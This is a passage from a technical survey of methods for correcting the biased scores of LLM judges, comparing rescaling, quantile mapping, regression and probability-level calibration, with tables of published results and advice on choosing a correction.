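| 0.3 | 1.40V | 0.91V |
| 0.5 | 1.00V | 0.75V |
| 0.7 | 0.60V | 0.51V |
| 0.9 | 0.20V | 0.19V |

At a correlation of 0.5, the rescaled scores have an error of $V$, the same as giving every item the average human score. Below 0.5, their error is larger. Rescaling adds little error only when the judge's scores already correlate strongly with human scores.

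A large comparison seems to contradict this. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested 17 corrections with four main judges on five datasets, all with five-point scales. It favours a form of quantile mapping that updates after each new anchor. The table gives medians, and the uncorrected figures were calculated from the published percentage changes. The distance between distributions is how far scores must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

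| Correction | Average absolute error | Distance between distributions | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.77 | about 0.36 | about 42% |
| Quantile mapping | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |

Isotonic regression made individual scores more accurate but moved the overall distribution further from the human one, as the theory predicts. Quantile mapping improved both, with no apparent trade-off. However, the study measured absolute error, which penalises large mistakes less than squared error does. It also compared each method's best result on the held-out data, which favours methods that the researchers tested repeatedly as anchors arrived. Isotonic regression was fitted once to all the anchors and tested only once. Quantile mapping's error averaged 0.61 over its whole run, compared with 0.63 for the best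 of the methods fitted once. The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction.

In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) separates three goals: the right average, accurate individual scores and the right distribution. Giving every item the average human score achieves only the first. Quantile mapping cannot turn a high judge score into a low corrected one, contrary to Morandi's warning, because the map never decreases. Its weakness is that it uses only the distributions of judge and human scores, not how the two scores are paired on each item. It would therefore produce the same map for a judge with the same score distribution whose scores were unrelated to quality, whereas a regression on enough anchors would be nearly flat and reveal the problem. Morandi suggests investigating the prompt instead of correcting the scores if the human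 score rises by less than about 0.3 points for each point on the judge's scale.

More flexible corrections need more anchors. Morandi's experiment used a simulated judge with a curved bias. With 100 anchors, a straight-line correction and a neural network were about equally accurate on individual items. With 1,500, the network's average error was 0.320 and the line's was 0.359.

### Old distributions and new items

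All of these methods assume that new items resemble the anchors in some way. The assumption is strongest when a method ranks the new items and then assigns them an old distribution of scores. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) does this to predict how satisfied a user is with a chatbot's replies. The judge ranks the replies in a new scenario, and the method assigns them scores based on the user's ratings in other scenarios. As with forced distributions for human raters, this fixes the average in advance, even if every new reply is worse. A developer who corrected the scores of two chatbot versions separately in this way would get the same average for both, even if one was much better.

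A fixed calibration map allows the average to change, but it is accurate only if a given judge score still means the same thing. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If half of the anchors are good, 75% of the accepted anchors are good. If only 20% of the new answers are good, that figure falls to 43%, even though the judge has not changed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes this point about corrections that estimate true quality directly from the judge's verdict. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that reusing one calibration set for several models can distort their estimated accuracy, and distorts comparisons between them even more.

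Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, measured how often corrections fail on new tasks. Eight small judges gave the probability that an answer was correct, in eight domains such as mathematics, coding and summarisation. The researchers fitted corrections in one domain and applied them in another, making 448 transfers in all.

| Correction | Transfers in which it made the probabilities worse |
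|---|---|
| S-shaped curve from the old domain (Platt scaling) | 34% |
| The same curve, adjusted for the estimated share of correct answers | 49% |
| One-parameter correction from 16 labelled answers in the new domain | 9% |

Each domain had only 40 answers, so the result of any single transfer is noisy, but fresh labels also had the advantage with answers from a second model. A few human scores from the new task seem to help more than a sophisticated adjustment of old ones.

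Climate scientists routinely apply quantile mapping to simulations and have met both problems. *Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling* (Maraun, 2013) showed for daily rainfall that quantile mapping cannot make up for the difference in detail between a coarse simulation and much finer observations. According to *Scaled distribution mapping* (Switanek et al., 2017), assuming that old corrections still hold in a new period can inflate or otherwise alter the climate change a model projects.

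### Correcting the probabilities

Expected scores can already separate items that share a printed score, so they are the fair baseline for corrections that change the judge's probabilities.

Contextual calibration, from *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), corrects for a model's preference for certain answers regardless of the item. The researcher replaces the item with an input such as "N/A", records the probability of each answer, then divides the probabilities for real items by these figures and normalises the results. With no examples in the prompt, this raised a 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy at sorting news by topic from 43.9% to 73.9%. But *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that "N/A" is not neutral when a task compares two texts, because replacing both with "N/A" makes them look like a match. A model judging similarity could then reasonably favour the top score, and the correction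 would wrongly penalise that score on real items.

Another method multiplies each probability by the ratio of the score's target frequency, $q(y)$, to its observed frequency in the judge's output, $p(y)$:

$$\tilde p(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

*Generative Calibration for In-Context Learning* (2023) assumes that every label should be equally common, and acknowledges that this is often false. Sato and colleagues adapted the method to judges, using a smooth curve fitted to human scores as the target. They averaged each item's ten sampled scores with weights of $q(y)/p(y)$ instead of equal weights.

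If all ten samples are 8s, the weights are equal and the result is still 8. If nine are 8s and one is a 7, the average can change a lot. Suppose the judge gives an 8 in 90% of all samples and a 7 in 5%, while the target rates are 30% and 25%. Each 8 then has a weight of 1/3 and the 7 has a weight of 5, so the average falls from 7.9 to 7.4. This helps if the judge gives 7s mostly to weaker items, but it magnifies noise if the 7 occurred by chance.

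The table shows the results before and after correction on English–German translations and English grammar corrections.

| Model | Kurtosis, translation | Correlation, translation | Kurtosis, grammar | Correlation, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 128.2 → 47.9 | 0.081 → 0.076 | 1.0 → 2.1 | 0.428 → 0.430 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.9 → 3.4 | 0.198 → 0.147 | 8.5 → 0.1 | 0.250 → 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.1 → 11.9 | 0.347 → 0.380 | 3.5 → 1.0 | 0.180 → 0.021 |
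| Qwen2 7B | 4.2 → 2.7 | 0.375 → 0.377 | 2.2 → 8.2 | 0.369 → 0.353 |

On translations, the kurtosis of the scores fell for all four models, but their correlation with human scores rose for two and fell for two. On grammar, Llama's scores became less concentrated but lost nearly all their correlation with human scores. Sato and colleagues suggest that the method helps judges that are already fairly accurate and harms weak ones. The translation results fit this, but on grammar Mistral improved even though it started well below Qwen2, which got slightly worse. A more natural-looking distribution therefore seems to be poor evidence that a correction has worked.

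### Asking the judge for random numbers

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure a model's preferred numbers by asking it to pick one at random from the scoring range. They average its probabilities over ten wordings of the request to get $P_{\text{random}}(y)$. A model without preferences would give every number the same probability, $U(y)$. The correction is

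$$B(y) = \log U(y) - \log P_{\text{random}}(y)$$

which is negative for numbers the model favours. They add $\lambda B(y)$ to the model's raw value (logit) for each score, convert the results to probabilities and calculate the expected score. The strength $\lambda$, between 0.1 and 1, comes from a set of items with human scores. At full strength and an ordinary temperature of 1, this amounts to dividing each score's probability by its probability in the random-number task. In a second version, the judging instructions come before the request for a random number, because preferences may depend on the task.

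They tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on four tasks. The table gives the average rank correlation with human scores. "Distribution calibration" is Sato and colleagues' method.

| Task | No correction | Contextual calibration | Distribution calibration | Random numbers | Random numbers, with task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat responses | 0.130 | 0.156 | 0.127 | 0.144 | 0.138 |
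| Summaries | 0.344 | 0.368 | 0.322 | 0.350 | 0.380 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.619 | 0.681 | 0.610 | 0.650 | 0.715 |
| Sentence relatedness | 0.563 | 0.628 | 0.558 | 0.581 | 0.617 |

The largest gain, 0.096 on sentence similarity, comes mostly from one model. Llama 3.1 8B, which barely worked as a judge before correction, improved from 0.075 to 0.470, and this accounts for 0.079 of the average gain. It still scored far below the other four models, which all reached about 0.70 or higher. Those four gained 0.022 on average, about the same as the 0.018 they gained from contextual calibration, an older and simpler method. Contextual calibration had lower squared error on both sentence tasks.

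On chat responses, all the correlations were low because of a weakness in the method. Most of the models gave a 3 to most responses on a scale of 0 to 4, while the most common human score was 4. But the models rarely picked 3 as a random number, so the correction raised its probability further. As in Ansari's results, the numbers that models preferred when picking at random differed from the scores that judges overuse. Asato and colleagues, however, attribute the low correlations to the models' limited ability to judge.

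The strength of the correction is hard to set. When Asato and colleagues allowed values of $\lambda$ up to 10, the task-specific version's average for summaries fell from 0.380 to 0.314, because the $\lambda$ that worked best on the tuning items did not suit the test items.

### Subtracting a smaller model's preferences

*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) found that models from the same family overuse similar scores. It used a small model to cancel the bias of a larger one, with $\log p_{\text{large}} - \lambda \log p_{\text{small}}$ as the corrected value for each score. The table shows the rank correlation between the model's scores and human ratings of summaries on four versions of a five-point scale.

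| Range | Qwen2.5 14B | Corrected with 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Corrected with 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.452 | 0.458 | 0.384 | 0.363 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.468 | 0.470 | 0.309 | 0.390 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.313 | 0.426 | 0.257 | 0.337 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.336 | 0.398 | 0.426 | 0.408 |
| Average | 0.392 | 0.438 | 0.344 | 0.375 |

Nearly all of Qwen's gain came on the two unusual ranges, and Llama's correlation fell on two of the four ranges. A developer who chose the best range for each model would have done about as well without the correction. The small model also has to be a poor judge, because otherwise the subtraction removes good judgments along with the bias. When a 7B model replaced the 3B one, Qwen's correlation on the 1–5 range fell from 0.470 to 0.282.

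### Choosing a correction

Converting the printed scores doesn't help rank individual items, because an increasing function cannot change their order. Expected scores are a better starting point, and correcting the probabilities is worth trying if the judge strongly favours one number and there are human scores to test the correction on. Conversion can matter when ranking models by their average scores, because a nonlinear function can reverse the order of two averages, as a score ceiling can.

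Regression on anchors from the current task is the safest way to get accurate individual scores. A straight line is enough for a few dozen anchors, while isotonic regression or something more flexible may do better with many more. Quantile mapping suits a report on the share of items at each level, provided that nobody relies on the individual scores.

These aims conflict when there is a pass mark. Suppose that human and judge scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and the pass mark is one standard deviation above the human mean, so 16% of items deserve to pass. If the judge's scores are rescaled to match the human distribution, 16% of items pass, but about 19% of decisions are wrong. If they are replaced by a regression's predictions of the human scores, only 2% pass, and about 15.5% of decisions are wrong. Failing every item would be wrong only 16% of the time, so neither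 method is much use for finding good items. A better method is to use the anchors to estimate how likely an item with each judge score is to deserve a pass, then set the cut-off according to whether a wrong pass or a wrong fail does more harm.

Corrections can help or harm decisions at a fixed threshold. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the two versions gave different pass/fail decisions on 33% of proposals, and isotonic regression on 48 anchors reduced this to 19%. But when Afrin and Shihab applied Platt curves from other domains and kept the threshold at 0.5, the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average decision cost rose from 0.507 to 0.728.
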